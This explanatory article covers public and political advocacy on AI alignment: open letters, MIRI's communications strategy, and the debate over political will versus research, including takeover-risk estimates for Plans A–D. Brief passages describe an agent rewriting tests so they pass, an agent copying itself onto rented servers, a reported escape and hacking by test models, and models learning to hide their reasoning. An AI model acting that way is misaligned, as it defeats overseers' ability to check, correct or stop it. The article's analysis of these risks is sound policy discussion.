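# Public and political engagement on AI alignment

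## What alignment is and how public engagement became an issue

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including when the system is more capable than they are. For about two decades, a few small groups of researchers worked on it, writing mainly for one another and for people who might join them. Many of them now argue that AI companies will not apply this research unless voters and politicians insist on it, and some have moved most of their effort from research to persuasion. Others in the field think this is a poor use of its few researchers and may do harm.

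Suppose a programmer tells an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) to make a piece of software pass its tests. The agent can fix the software, or it can rewrite the tests so that anything passes. Rewriting the tests satisfies the instruction but defeats its purpose, and an agent that does this is misaligned. The programmer will probably find out the same day. Alignment researchers worry about systems so capable that nobody would discover such behavior, or that nobody could do much about it afterwards.

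Researchers use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. For example, an AI agent might copy itself onto rented computers in a dozen countries and earn the money to pay for them, so switching off the original would not stop the copies. Some researchers consider loss of control an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanent, severe loss of humanity's power over its future. This is not a consensus view. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take the danger seriously, but they cite several surveys in which both experts and the public considered an AI catastrophe unlikely.

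A technical safety measure is anything developers or outsiders do to a system, or around it, to reduce such dangers. Before releasing a model, a company might give an independent team three weeks to try to extract instructions for a bioweapon from it, and hold the model back if the team succeeds. Other measures include monitoring a model in use and letting outside auditors inspect how a company handles incidents.

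Much alignment research is done by frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Some is done by nonprofits, such as the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, and by university researchers, such as Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Stuart Russell at Berkeley. A few governments have also set up institutes, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, whose staff test models and advise officials. But an outside researcher who finds a better way to test a model cannot make a company use it. The company has to agree or a law has to require it, so alignment is a political issue as well as a technical one.

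### Awareness, concern, salience and political will

Discussions of public opinion on AI often conflate awareness, concern, salience and political will. A voter is aware of the issue if she has heard that AI systems could escape human control, and concerned if the prospect worries her. Salience is how high an issue ranks among the problems that people name or vote on, so AI has low salience for her if she picks her candidate for his plans on rents and hospitals. Political will is the readiness of the people who make and enforce policy to act on a problem even when doing so harms their own interests. A senator shows it when she votes for compulsory testing of AI models knowing that the industry will pay for her opponent's advertisements.

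People can be concerned about AI without ranking it high among their priorities. In various polls that Trippenbach and colleagues collected, around 60 percent of people said they were concerned about loss of control over AI. Yet when the Seismic Foundation, where two of them work, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five Western countries in June 2025, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that this gap matters because the public influences policy mainly on the issues it ranks high, and lobbies and institutions decide the rest among themselves.

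The case for public engagement therefore depends on a sequence of steps:

1. Researchers tell people outside their field about the danger.
2. The public listens, grows concerned and ranks the issue high.
3. Groups organise that concern into pressure.
4. Legislators and officials find the political will to act.
5. AI companies adopt technical safety measures.

The outside route seeks influence through protest, petitions, media campaigns and votes. MIRI argued in a 2024 strategy paper that elected politicians want to please their constituents, so public demand for regulation makes it more likely. On the inside route, researchers brief officials and executives in private or serve as their expert advisers, without involving the public. For most of the field's history, this was nearly the only route anyone took.

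### How a closed field came to address the public

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality. After looking into the question, Yudkowsky concluded that he had been completely wrong, and around 2003 the group turned to alignment. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, recounts this history in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) and adds that MIRI had mostly directed its outreach at technical audiences who might do relevant research.

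The rest of the field also kept its discussions private for years, among researchers, executives and the policymakers they could reach directly, as Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes. This was partly because many feared that publicity would start a race to build the systems they dreaded. The fear had some basis. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, on the dangers of AI that far surpasses human ability, took existential risk from obscure blogs to the New York Times bestseller list. By Transformer's account, the book was also part of the motivation for founding OpenAI.

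Public statements in those years addressed other scientists. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, circulated an open letter whose signatories wanted more research on how to gain the benefits of AI and avoid its pitfalls. The letter contained nothing that would have alarmed a company. The institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 11,251 signatures for it.

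The next letter came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), published on 22 March, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs would not. During the pause, companies and independent experts were to write shared safety protocols, which outside auditors would check. Goudarzi (2023), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, put the early signatories at more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders; the total later reached 31,810. According to The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*, the letter made headlines but had no effect on the industry's pace.

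On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a much shorter statement, a single sentence saying that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed by the day it appeared. The sentence committed nobody to a policy, which made it easier to sign than a demand to stop work. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize. Meta's leaders did not sign. According to the Center's *Statement on AI Risk*, the purpose was to create "common knowledge", so that people who privately took the gravest risks seriously could see how many others did.

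It is doubtful that the two letters reached the wider public. Trippenbach and colleagues found that internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout, while searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Searches are a crude gauge, since many people read about a subject without looking it up. MIRI saw the same events as a breakthrough. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *TIME*, in which he demanded an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, opened a US Senate forum on AI by asking those present for their probability of doom. Both observations can be right if the letters impressed senators and journalists but few others.

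In January 2024, Bourgon announced that MIRI would probably put policy and communications ahead of research from then on, because it had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and had gained a little hope that governments might agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. He wrote that such efforts seemed "very unlikely to save us", but less unlikely than anything else he knew of. A colleague dissented in the same document, arguing that MIRI's real advantage lay in research and that over the next one to three years it would achieve more by influencing decision-makers in the labs and building a scientific consensus than by hoping for substantial regulation. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum, where Bourgon posted the update, predicted that MIRI would fail to gain political influence and would put people off technical work.

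MIRI's communications strategy followed on 29 May 2024. MIRI wanted to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It planned to say so bluntly because, in its view, people at other organisations agreed in private but softened the message in public. Its main audience was policymakers and their staff, followed by their advisers, especially those with a background in national security, and then the general public. MIRI also made a more modest request, asking governments and labs to build an "off-switch", the legal and technical means to halt dangerous development if they decided to. It left protests to other groups. It suggested that insiders who had "largely kept silent" about existential risk start by talking to friends and family. Its planned projects included a short book for general readers.

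Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, published the book in 2025 as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It argues that if any group anywhere builds superintelligence with techniques like today's, every person on Earth will die. The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. Reviewers either recommended it or dismissed it, and its endorsers were as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon. Interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares drew millions of views. MIRI (2025) also reported that several members of Congress had said the book was valuable to their thinking. MIRI made this claim in a fundraising appeal, though a fairly candid one that called it too early to assess the book's impact with confidence and disclosed that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than it earned. The communications team responsible for this work had about seven full-time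 members.

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its Statement on Superintelligence. The pause proposed in 2023 would have ended after six months, but this statement called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Fortune (2025) reported more than 1,000 signatories at the launch, and the Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015. The two figures are not directly comparable, because members of the public can sign online and an interim total of 71,390 included 5,000 names from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* described the signatories, who included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and politicians of left and right, as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. In a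 poll released with the statement, 64 percent of US adults agreed that superintelligence should wait until it is provably safe and controllable. This result indicates concern about superintelligence, but not how important respondents consider AI compared with issues such as rents or hospitals.

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another firm, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published the next letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta were among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need. Nolan (2026) pointed out in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they did not ask anyone to slow down.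 OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request, and OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

How well the letter represents the industry's staff is debatable. The blogger Zvi, who thought it the most important open letter in years, reproduced a rough count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Based on LinkedIn staff numbers, the count estimated that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's employees had signed, along with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Soares found the text too soft. He objected that saying a good future "is not guaranteed" was a mild way to describe a disagreement among experts over whether AI has a 2 to 20 percent chance of destroying civilization or a chance above 90 percent. Zvi replied that a more explicit letter would have lost signatures. In September,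 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and used blunter language, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in posts that reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune (2026).

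## The argument that safety research needs political will

The employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier" work for the companies that could slow down, yet they addressed their request to a government. A few weeks earlier, in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2026), who runs the French think tank CeSIA, had given a reason to look to governments. He argues that researchers already know plenty of ways to make AI safer, but companies don't use them because too few people with the power to insist on them believe there is a problem. He concludes that extra effort would do more good in advocacy than in research, though he tells readers to discount this somewhat because his think tank does advocacy.

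His argument rests on four premises:

1. Researchers already know useful technical safety measures.
2. Companies that compete with one another do not fully apply them.
3. Only enforcement or a coordinated slowdown will change that.
4. Enforcement and slowdowns require political will.

The last is close to true by definition. The others need evidence, and the evidence for them is uneven.

### Whether useful measures are already known

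Buck Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to get safe work out of AI systems that may be misaligned. Five years ago he thought solving misalignment would take a brilliant insight. Segerie quotes him as saying that there is now "a list of 40 things", none of them apparently very hard, that would probably remove most of the problem if companies did them. Shlegeris added that he had drastically lowered his estimate of how many of them companies have the time or appetite for. One reader of the essay vaguely recalled a later clarification that Shlegeris meant systems of roughly human ability, not superintelligence.

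Frontier developers have published their own plans. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025) sets out technical approaches to misalignment and to misuse, in which a person deliberately does harm with a model. Researchers at Anthropic describe a cycle that does not require solving alignment first. Staff audit a model at several points during training, using many methods in parallel. If they see signs of misalignment, they look quickly for the approximate cause, rewind training as far as necessary and try again. If the model keeps failing in the same way, they change plans and try to explain why alignment looks intractable.

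*We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, rates Google's plan as the best from any frontier developer but lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to succeed. If each condition independently had a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance of all eight holding would be only 43 percent. The premise is safe if it means that researchers can name measures worth applying to today's models, but much less safe if it means that those measures would be enough.

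### Whether companies apply what they know

Segerie's main evidence here is a set of ratings by SaferAI, an organisation that scores how well AI companies manage risk. The highest score is Anthropic's, at 35 percent. A company that copied the best practice found at each of its rivals would score 59 percent. So even the leader could gain 24 points without inventing anything. (Segerie calls the 35 percent current in his essay, but dates it to 2024 in an FAQ he wrote a week later, so it may be out of date.)

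The same ratings also count mildly against his argument, though. The other 41 points are for things that no company does, and readers cannot tell from a score whether companies are unwilling to do them or do not know how.

He also cites a mistake at Anthropic. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers hope to catch misbehavior by reading it. This works only if developers do not train the model to make its reasoning look good, because a model trained that way may learn to write innocent reasoning whatever it is doing. Anthropic has acknowledged that it accidentally trained models this way more than once, which is a failure of basic process at the company with the best score. But an accident is weaker evidence for the premise than a refusal would be, since competition may have had little to do with it.

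Jason Green-Lowe directed the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied the US Congress for AI safety laws. He attributes the shortfall to incentives, because a company that releases a risky model keeps most of the profit and glory while everybody on Earth shares the danger. In his view, no developer is both able and willing to delay a model by even three weeks to finish the tests it needs.

Yet Green-Lowe expects good technical ideas to spread mostly on their own, without a political push. Programmers and executives want models that follow the spirit of their instructions, inventors want credit, and their colleagues want to keep up with the field, so an affordable alignment method needs little promotion beyond a few conferences. Governance ideas, which concern what companies may build, who gets access to it and how it is tested, do not spread this way, because someone powerful usually expects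 to lose from them.

If he is right, much alignment research doesn't need political will, though this depends largely on what counts as "affordable". *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft notes by the researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Thomas Larsen, says that competitors will use an alignment method if it takes little enough time and money, but that those racing hard will skip one that takes a lot of either. For them, three weeks of testing is a long delay even if the tests cost nothing to run.

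Some safety measures that need few resources also spread slowly, for reasons unrelated to politics. Segerie mentions constitutional classifiers, which screen a model's inputs and outputs for dangerous content. He considers them among the most effective defences against misuse. More than a year after the paper describing them appeared, nobody had published a ready-to-use version, so a small team at each company may have to rebuild them from scratch. A few engineers could fix that without political support.

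### What enforcement or a slowdown might achieve

Segerie infers from the poor state of voluntary adoption that "implementation has to come from enforcement". This is a little hasty, since he also urges employees of AI companies to press for stronger commitments from inside, which would make no sense if only governments could change what a company does. Laws already in force will provide some evidence of how much more governments can do, but the European Commission's powers to enforce its code of practice for AI models date only from August 2026. For now, the best-known attempt to quantify what governments could achieve is a set of guesses by Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist.

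Greenblatt sorts possible futures by how hard the world tries to prevent an AI takeover. With details from later descriptions, they are roughly these:

- Plan A: the United States and China agree to slow down, and they enforce the agreement.
- Plan B: the United States sabotages rival AI projects abroad to gain time.
- Plan C: a responsible company is 1 to 12 months ahead of its competitors and spends most of that lead on safety.
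- Plan D: companies race, and perhaps ten people inside each one try to get safety measures adopted.

According to Segerie, Greenblatt first put the risk of takeover at about 45 percent under Plan D and about 7 percent under Plan A, a relative reduction of 84 percent. He later raised the Plan A figure to about 19 percent and kept Plan D at about 45, which makes the relative reduction 58 percent. A reduction of about 84 percent would now require a near-ideal version of Plan A. Greenblatt noted that he had defined the plans somewhat differently the second time, so not all of the change reflects new pessimism.

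These estimates are one person's judgements, and there are no past takeovers to base them on. Greenblatt is a good forecaster. According to Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, he ranked second among 413 entries for the accuracy of his AI forecasts in 2025. But success at predicting a year of AI progress may not carry over to predicting whether AI systems seize power. One revision nearly tripled the Plan A figure. The draft notes by Greenblatt and Larsen also call a misaligned takeover "arguably the most likely outcome" of Plan C. This is hard to reconcile with a risk of only 45 percent under the less careful Plan D, unless they mean only that takeover is more likely than any other single outcome.

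The gap in risk between two plans is also a poor guide to what one more advocate can achieve. Suppose, for illustration, that a campaign raises the chance of Plan A from 2 to 5 percent, and that the world otherwise follows Plan D. On Greenblatt's revised figures, the overall risk would fall by 3 percent of 26 points, or about 0.8 of a point. That could be a lot for a small campaign to achieve. But a research project that took one point off the risk under Plan D would do slightly better and would not need a treaty. Greenblatt considers Plan A unlikely but worth pushing for.

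The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, works out Plan A year by year. Greenblatt contributed to it, and the group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, who also worked on the project, explains the mechanism. The United States and China take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few companies can design or make. They trace existing chips through customer records and large data centers' electricity use, then move them to licensed sites that each side's auditors may inspect. The project estimates that this would account for 98.5 percent of existing chips, so neither country could train a dangerous model on a large scale without the other noticing.

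Political will may not be enough, because a government can be willing to slow AI down and still be bad at it. Plan A also requires regulators to restrain improvements in algorithms, which are much harder to find than chips. One critic, responding to the AI Futures Project, imagined an American agency with 200 staff trying to learn why an Indian company's model had improved. By the time the two countries' regulators talk seriously, companies elsewhere have probably copied the method, and the president is busy with a war. The critic doubted that such a system could slow progress more than twofold, and would rather destroy the chip factories and the machines that equip them, since governments are better at controlling physical objects. One of the project's members replied that a world with the will for Plan A might well have the will to destroy the factories too, and that doing so might be as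 good or better.

### Why governance ideas need advocates

Green-Lowe expresses the value of the movement's governance work as Q × P, where Q is the quality of its ideas and P is the power of its advocacy. If P is close to zero, improving Q achieves almost nothing. He fears a glut of "orphaned" proposals that have been thoroughly researched and vetted but that no politician has taken up.

One reason Green-Lowe gives is opposition from technology companies, which have skilled lobbyists and famous chief executives. The chair of a congressional committee will hesitate to antagonise them without the support of a strong coalition. The other reason is that congressional staff lack time. He imagines a staffer who works 3,000 hours a year and covers six areas of policy. That leaves 500 hours for technology and telecommunications, and 25 for AI if it is one of 20 topics in that area. With 25 AI proposals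 in circulation, each gets one hour a year, which interruptions cut to 20 or 30 minutes. A staffer who recently graduated in politics and has never written code will probably give up halfway through a paper on mandatory security audits, even if no lobbyist intervenes.

A toy example with invented numbers shows what the multiplication implies for a technical safety measure. Suppose all developers contribute equally to a total risk of 100 units, and a measure halves the risk from each developer that uses it. The table shows the remaining risk, with a perfect measure for comparison.

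| Effect of the measure where used | 20% of developers adopt it | 80% of developers adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the risk | 90 | 60 |
| Removes the risk entirely | 80 | 20 |

A measure that halves the risk from each developer who adopts it illustrates Segerie's case. If the total risk is 100 units, raising adoption from 20 to 80 percent removes 30 units, while perfecting the measure at 20 percent adoption removes only 10. But perfecting the measure removes 40 units once 80 percent of developers use it, so successful advocacy makes research more valuable. The example also overstates the benefit of advocacy by treating all developers alike. If the 20 percent who refuse are the most reckless and account for half the total risk, 80 percent adoption of the original measure leaves 75 units, not 60.

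Even a measure with little opposition can take a long time to become law. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the makings of a dangerous virus by post, is fairly cheap, and the US government's AI Action Plan mentions it, but Segerie complains that it is still not mandatory. He adds that laws also have to be enforced. The European Union has barely enforced its Digital Services Act against social media companies, and he thinks the same could happen with its AI Act.

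Segerie most wants to persuade the 100 to 1,000 officials, advisers and journalists who shape AI policy, rather than voters. He charts their progress from bare awareness of the danger to championing action on it. He regards public pressure as useful but mostly separate. One reader countered with MIRI's point that elected politicians want to please their constituents. Segerie replied that public opinion influences politicians too loosely and slowly to matter much on the timescale he expects. Someone could therefore accept all four of his premises and still doubt that mass campaigns are the way to act on them.

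### Research may still be the limit

Nobody knows a reliable method for aligning a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* is the classic statement of the problem. He thinks people could solve alignment given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but argues that they will have neither, because the first serious failure could leave no chance to try again. On this view, applying all 40 of Shlegeris's measures might make today's models safer without reducing the main danger.

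Segerie grants that nobody can robustly align a superintelligence and that even Plan A might not suffice, but argues that a harder problem needs more time and that political will is how to get it. He also argues that companies would learn from applying the measures they already have. Incident reports and outside tests could show when current methods begin to fail, but companies are reluctant to collect such data voluntarily because someone might use it to restrict them.

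This is a good reply, but it changes the argument. Segerie began with known measures that companies neglect. He ends with a slowdown meant to give researchers time to find measures that nobody has yet. In that case, research is the limit after all, and politics determines how long researchers have. His title allows for this. He first called the essay "Political Will, Not Research" and added "the current bottleneck" because some research bears directly on getting governments to act.

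Soares doubts that time alone would be enough. He calls Plan A the best concrete vision of a good future he has seen, but expects that people using AI systems to work on alignment would probably settle on wrong answers and press ahead. He hopes the attempt would frighten world leaders into Plan S, a complete shutdown of the race to superintelligence. The AI Futures Project takes Plan S seriously but does not recommend it, because it thinks such an agreement would be unstable and hard to win support for.

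### Early law may lock in bad rules

In Green-Lowe's formula, a harmful idea has a negative Q, so stronger advocacy makes the result worse. Dean Ball, a policy analyst and former White House adviser on AI, fears something like this. According to Segerie, Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but believes that a bias toward action produces bad rules that persist. He also has so little confidence in the US government's competence and motives that light regulation seems safer to him.

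Segerie traces the disagreement to how likely each man thinks a catastrophe is. He says that if the chance of a takeover is about even, the risk of doing nothing is far greater than the risk of locking in a bad law, and that current rules are flawed anyway. But a high chance of catastrophe also makes a bad law more harmful, as well as making a good one more valuable. For example, one of his readers suggested that future models may keep learning after their release, so a campaign for compulsory tests could do harm if the tests only suit models that stay fixed. Segerie agreed that continual learning would probably break many of today's tests. He hopes that good risk management would reveal the problem, which is plausible if the regulator can rewrite its tests itself but less so if it needs a legislature to change them.

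Plan A raised similar worries. The policy researcher Séb Krier complained that it "bakes in too much" and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* said that he had seriously misrepresented the scenario and that the opposite was true. Tom Davidson's criticism, which was received as more constructive, raised what he calls the dry tinder problem. Computing power keeps accumulating during a slowdown, so if the deal collapses, the race that follows could be much faster and more dangerous than if nobody had slowed down. The post *Plan A by AI 2040* answers that speed may not be a major cause of the danger and that what people have learned about alignment by then could matter more, though neither side can point to a precedent.

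People who expect no superintelligence soon have a simpler reason to object, because they see only downsides in even a well-designed slowdown. The journalist Timothy B. Lee found Plan A so implausible that he did not know where to start, and described an "epistemic chasm" between those who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence and those who do not. Zvi does not share Lee's view but agrees that anyone who does should oppose the plan and say so.

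### Political will may rise without help

Governments may come to take the risks seriously on their own as AI grows more alarming. In *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario, they do so late and without much prompting from advocates. In that case, advocacy would add little, and the shortage would be in verification, the technical means for the United States and China to check that they are each keeping their promises.

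Segerie partly concedes this objection, acknowledging that Mythos, an Anthropic model whose hacking ability alarmed governments in 2026, may have done more to raise political awareness of cyber risks than all civil-society groups combined. But the attention was mostly limited to hacking. People in the ministerial offices he visited asked him whether Mythos was just hype, and the US executive order that followed did not address loss of control. He expects later shocks to have the same limited effect unless someone has prepared officials to interpret them. He also thinks basic verification is already good enough to start using.

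Alexander is less relaxed about the equipment for monitoring data centers under Plan A. He estimates that it needs another one to two years of work, and he has recommended grants to organisations that are building it. He cites Milton Friedman's remark that real political change happens only in a crisis, when the future belongs to whoever has a plausible plan ready. One of Segerie's readers used the same idea to defend research, since somebody has to write the plans. Segerie answered that politicians in a crisis choose plans that already have champions and come from people they already trust. He also believes that a catastrophe may be only a few years away. If so, engineers would need to start work on the monitoring equipment well before politicians are ready to use it.

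## Why technical researchers have avoided public engagement

Alignment researchers can explain the danger better than most people, but few of them do so as a job. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe used the websites of American AI governance organisations, with some help from LinkedIn, to sort their staff by job title. He counted researchers, fellows and policy analysts as researchers, counted communications directors and government relations staff as advocates, and classified managers by what their teams did. He found 202.5 full-time researchers and 55.75 full-time advocates, the ratio of about 3.6 to one that Segerie quotes.

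Green-Lowe found almost three researchers per advocate, even after a generous allowance for researchers who brief officials on the side. He left out technical alignment researchers, so the field as a whole almost certainly leans further toward research than his count shows. He also left out the ten people at his own organisation, which was about to run out of money. He was arguing for more advocacy at the time, but anyone can repeat the count from public pages.

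Technical researchers have avoided public engagement partly for reasons they give openly and partly because of pressures they may prefer not to mention.

### Attention might speed up the race

The fear that publicity would start a race rests largely on the example of OpenAI, whose founders heard the warnings about AI and responded by starting another competitor. In a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, Sam Altman called Bostrom's *Superintelligence* "the best thing I've seen on this topic". That May, in an email reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, he told Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google got there first. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* reports that Altman has also credited Yudkowsky with being "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI,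 and that Yudkowsky helped introduce DeepMind's founders to their first funder.

Musk tells the story differently. In April 2026, he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI that the company began with an insult from Google's co-founder Larry Page, who he says called him a "specieist" (Fortune, 2026). The two accounts are compatible, since Musk probably quarrelled with Page about AI because he was already worried about it. According to a commenter on *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, Musk and Altman had both read Bostrom's book, and both met Bostrom in 2015.

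Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, thinks early advocates of AI safety achieved the opposite of their goal, which he calls "pessimization", by raising awareness before they had much to ask for. Anyone who warns against a technology also tells people that it is possible and powerful. If the warning comes without a good proposal for what to do, most of those who act on it will do so for their own purposes. For example, a campaign against mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which might be catastrophic if released) could give someone the idea of making it.

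Segerie partly agrees, but says that advocates now have plenty to ask for, such as enforcement of the European code of practice. *"Pessimization" is Just Ordinary Failure*, a reply to Ngo on the forum LessWrong, makes a more basic objection. It argues that activists usually work against strong forces, so they sometimes lose, make costly mistakes or see opportunists exploit their cause. It says critics should compare them with whoever would have taken their place, not with activists who never err. Without the AI safety community, it argues, the people thinking about advanced AI in the 2000s would have been optimists who hardly noticed the risks. Ngo conceded that the concept could become a way to demoralise people who try things, and said it would count against the idea if he failed to specify the mechanisms more precisely.

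Altman's email assumed that Google was already trying to build advanced AI, so some kind of race was likely whatever Bostrom wrote. OpenAI probably sped up that race, but nobody can say by how much.

Ngo's later history of the field, *What just happened?* (2026), also weakens the case for silence. He argues that alignment researchers sped up AI mainly through their technical work. If he is even partly right, avoiding publicity did little to slow the AI race. Several alignment researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, and OpenAI used it to make its language models follow instructions. Others joined WebGPT, a project to let a model browse the internet, partly because they thought it would make models more honest. A researcher on the team described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Paul Christiano,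 who led much of the work on human feedback, disputes that it was very important to ChatGPT.

The argument for secrecy is weaker now that everybody has heard of ChatGPT. It has more force when applied to governments, which might respond to a warning by building powerful AI themselves. Segerie, who wants more advocacy, saw something like this in Europe after the release of Mythos. He had hoped the model would make officials take safety seriously, but they responded with "a big push for sovereignty", and safety seemed to become even less of a priority.

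### What advocacy does to a scientist's credibility

Segerie says his think tank gets invited to technical and diplomatic meetings partly because people regard it as a serious organisation, and that groups which only do advocacy can get only so far in international institutions. After the 2026 AI summit in Delhi, Dean Ball reported that global policy circles consider it impolite to talk about very powerful AI, because many people in those circles hear "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as an American imperialist idea. Segerie argues that a mature field has both inside and outside voices, so the risk advocacy poses to some organisations is no reason for the whole field to do little of it. That is reasonable, but it doesn't help a researcher decide whether to be an inside or an outside voice.

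Nobody seems to have tested whether AI researchers lose credibility by campaigning. The closest evidence comes from climate science. In summer 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University showed more than 1,200 American adults the biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr. Dave Wilson, and one of six Facebook posts by him, which ranged from plain information to support for a particular policy. A co-author describes the experiment in The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*. Five of the posts did not harm his credibility or that of his colleagues, according to ScienceBlog's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists*. The exception was a post in favour of building more nuclear power plants. The post calling for limits on carbon dioxide from power plants also supported a specific policy, but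 it did not harm his credibility.

This is encouraging for would-be advocates, but readers saw only one post by a stranger, which is very different from years of campaigning. *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017) reports that Simon Donner, a climate scientist who wrote a commentary on the experiment, warned colleagues not to take it as a "green light" to say anything without thinking of the repercussions. Nobody appears to have directly replicated the experiment. *Controversy matters*, by some of the researchers who ran the experiment, examined the role of controversy and observed that strong feelings for and against advocacy were based more on assumptions and anecdote than on evidence.

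Taking sides in party politics looks more dangerous. The journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden in the 2020 US presidential election, and *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* reports an experiment on how the endorsement affected trust. Trump supporters who learned of it trusted *Nature* less and rated US scientists in general as less well informed and less impartial. The effect on views of scientists in general (coefficients of -0.13 and -0.16) was considerably smaller than the effect on trust in the journal, but those scientists had not endorsed anyone. Biden supporters' trust in scientists did not rise by a statistically significant amount.

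Together, these experiments suggest that the public tolerates scientists who ask for something popular, and is less forgiving when they ask for something divisive or take a party's side. By that standard, a call to delay superintelligence is fairly safe, since 64 percent of US adults in the 2025 poll agreed with it, but endorsing a candidate is not.

AI researchers also face problems that Dr. Wilson did not. Many work for companies that profit when people think AI is powerful, which explains the suspicion of hype that Segerie encountered over Mythos. Researchers who warn about AI also often talk about their own fears and give their personal odds of disaster. *Narratives of hope and concern?* points out that less is known about how including personal views and feelings in a message affects a scientist's credibility.

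The opinion of other scientists also matters. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes credibility with the public from credibility with other scientists, who are the only people able to judge whether someone's work is objective. Kotcher's team measured only credibility with the public. A young researcher who wants a university post may care more about what a hiring committee thinks, although the example of the atomic scientists who campaigned after 1945 suggests that eminent researchers, at least, can do a good deal of advocacy without losing their standing.

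### Whether politics spoils careful reasoning

Much of the early field grew out of the rationalist community around LessWrong, whose members try to notice their own biases and often quote the maxim that politics is the mind-killer. In 2022, a post there proposed that more people work on buying time instead of on technical research. According to Segerie, the community's prevailing answer was that outreach backfires when done badly, and that they would do it badly. He thinks this was probably a reasonable conclusion at the time.

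Public argument about AI has become cruder. Field (2025) notes in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that online debate had begun to turn tribal, with "doomer" and "accelerationist" used as insults. Coalitions also tempt people to say what suits their allies. One commenter on *What mistakes has the AI safety movement made?* did not object to a pause in AI development but was put off when the protest group PauseAI tried to ally with opponents of AI art.

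But as Ngo remembers it, the discussion was not honest even in private. His main example is the "overhang" argument, which rests on the same worry about accumulated computing power as Davidson's dry tinder problem. Some researchers inferred that faster progress now would mean slower and safer progress later. Ngo says that people applied this to whatever they already wanted to speed up, from algorithms to investment, and assumed that something else would slow progress down. He says their colleagues were too charitable, or too afraid of powerful people, to point this out. He includes himself, having recently discovered that he once downvoted a critical post because he was scared that the field would alienate OpenAI.

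Ngo is arguing for a position, and others who were there may remember the events differently. Still, no voters or journalists were involved in these mistakes, and outside scrutiny might have caught some of them.

### Research brings status and money

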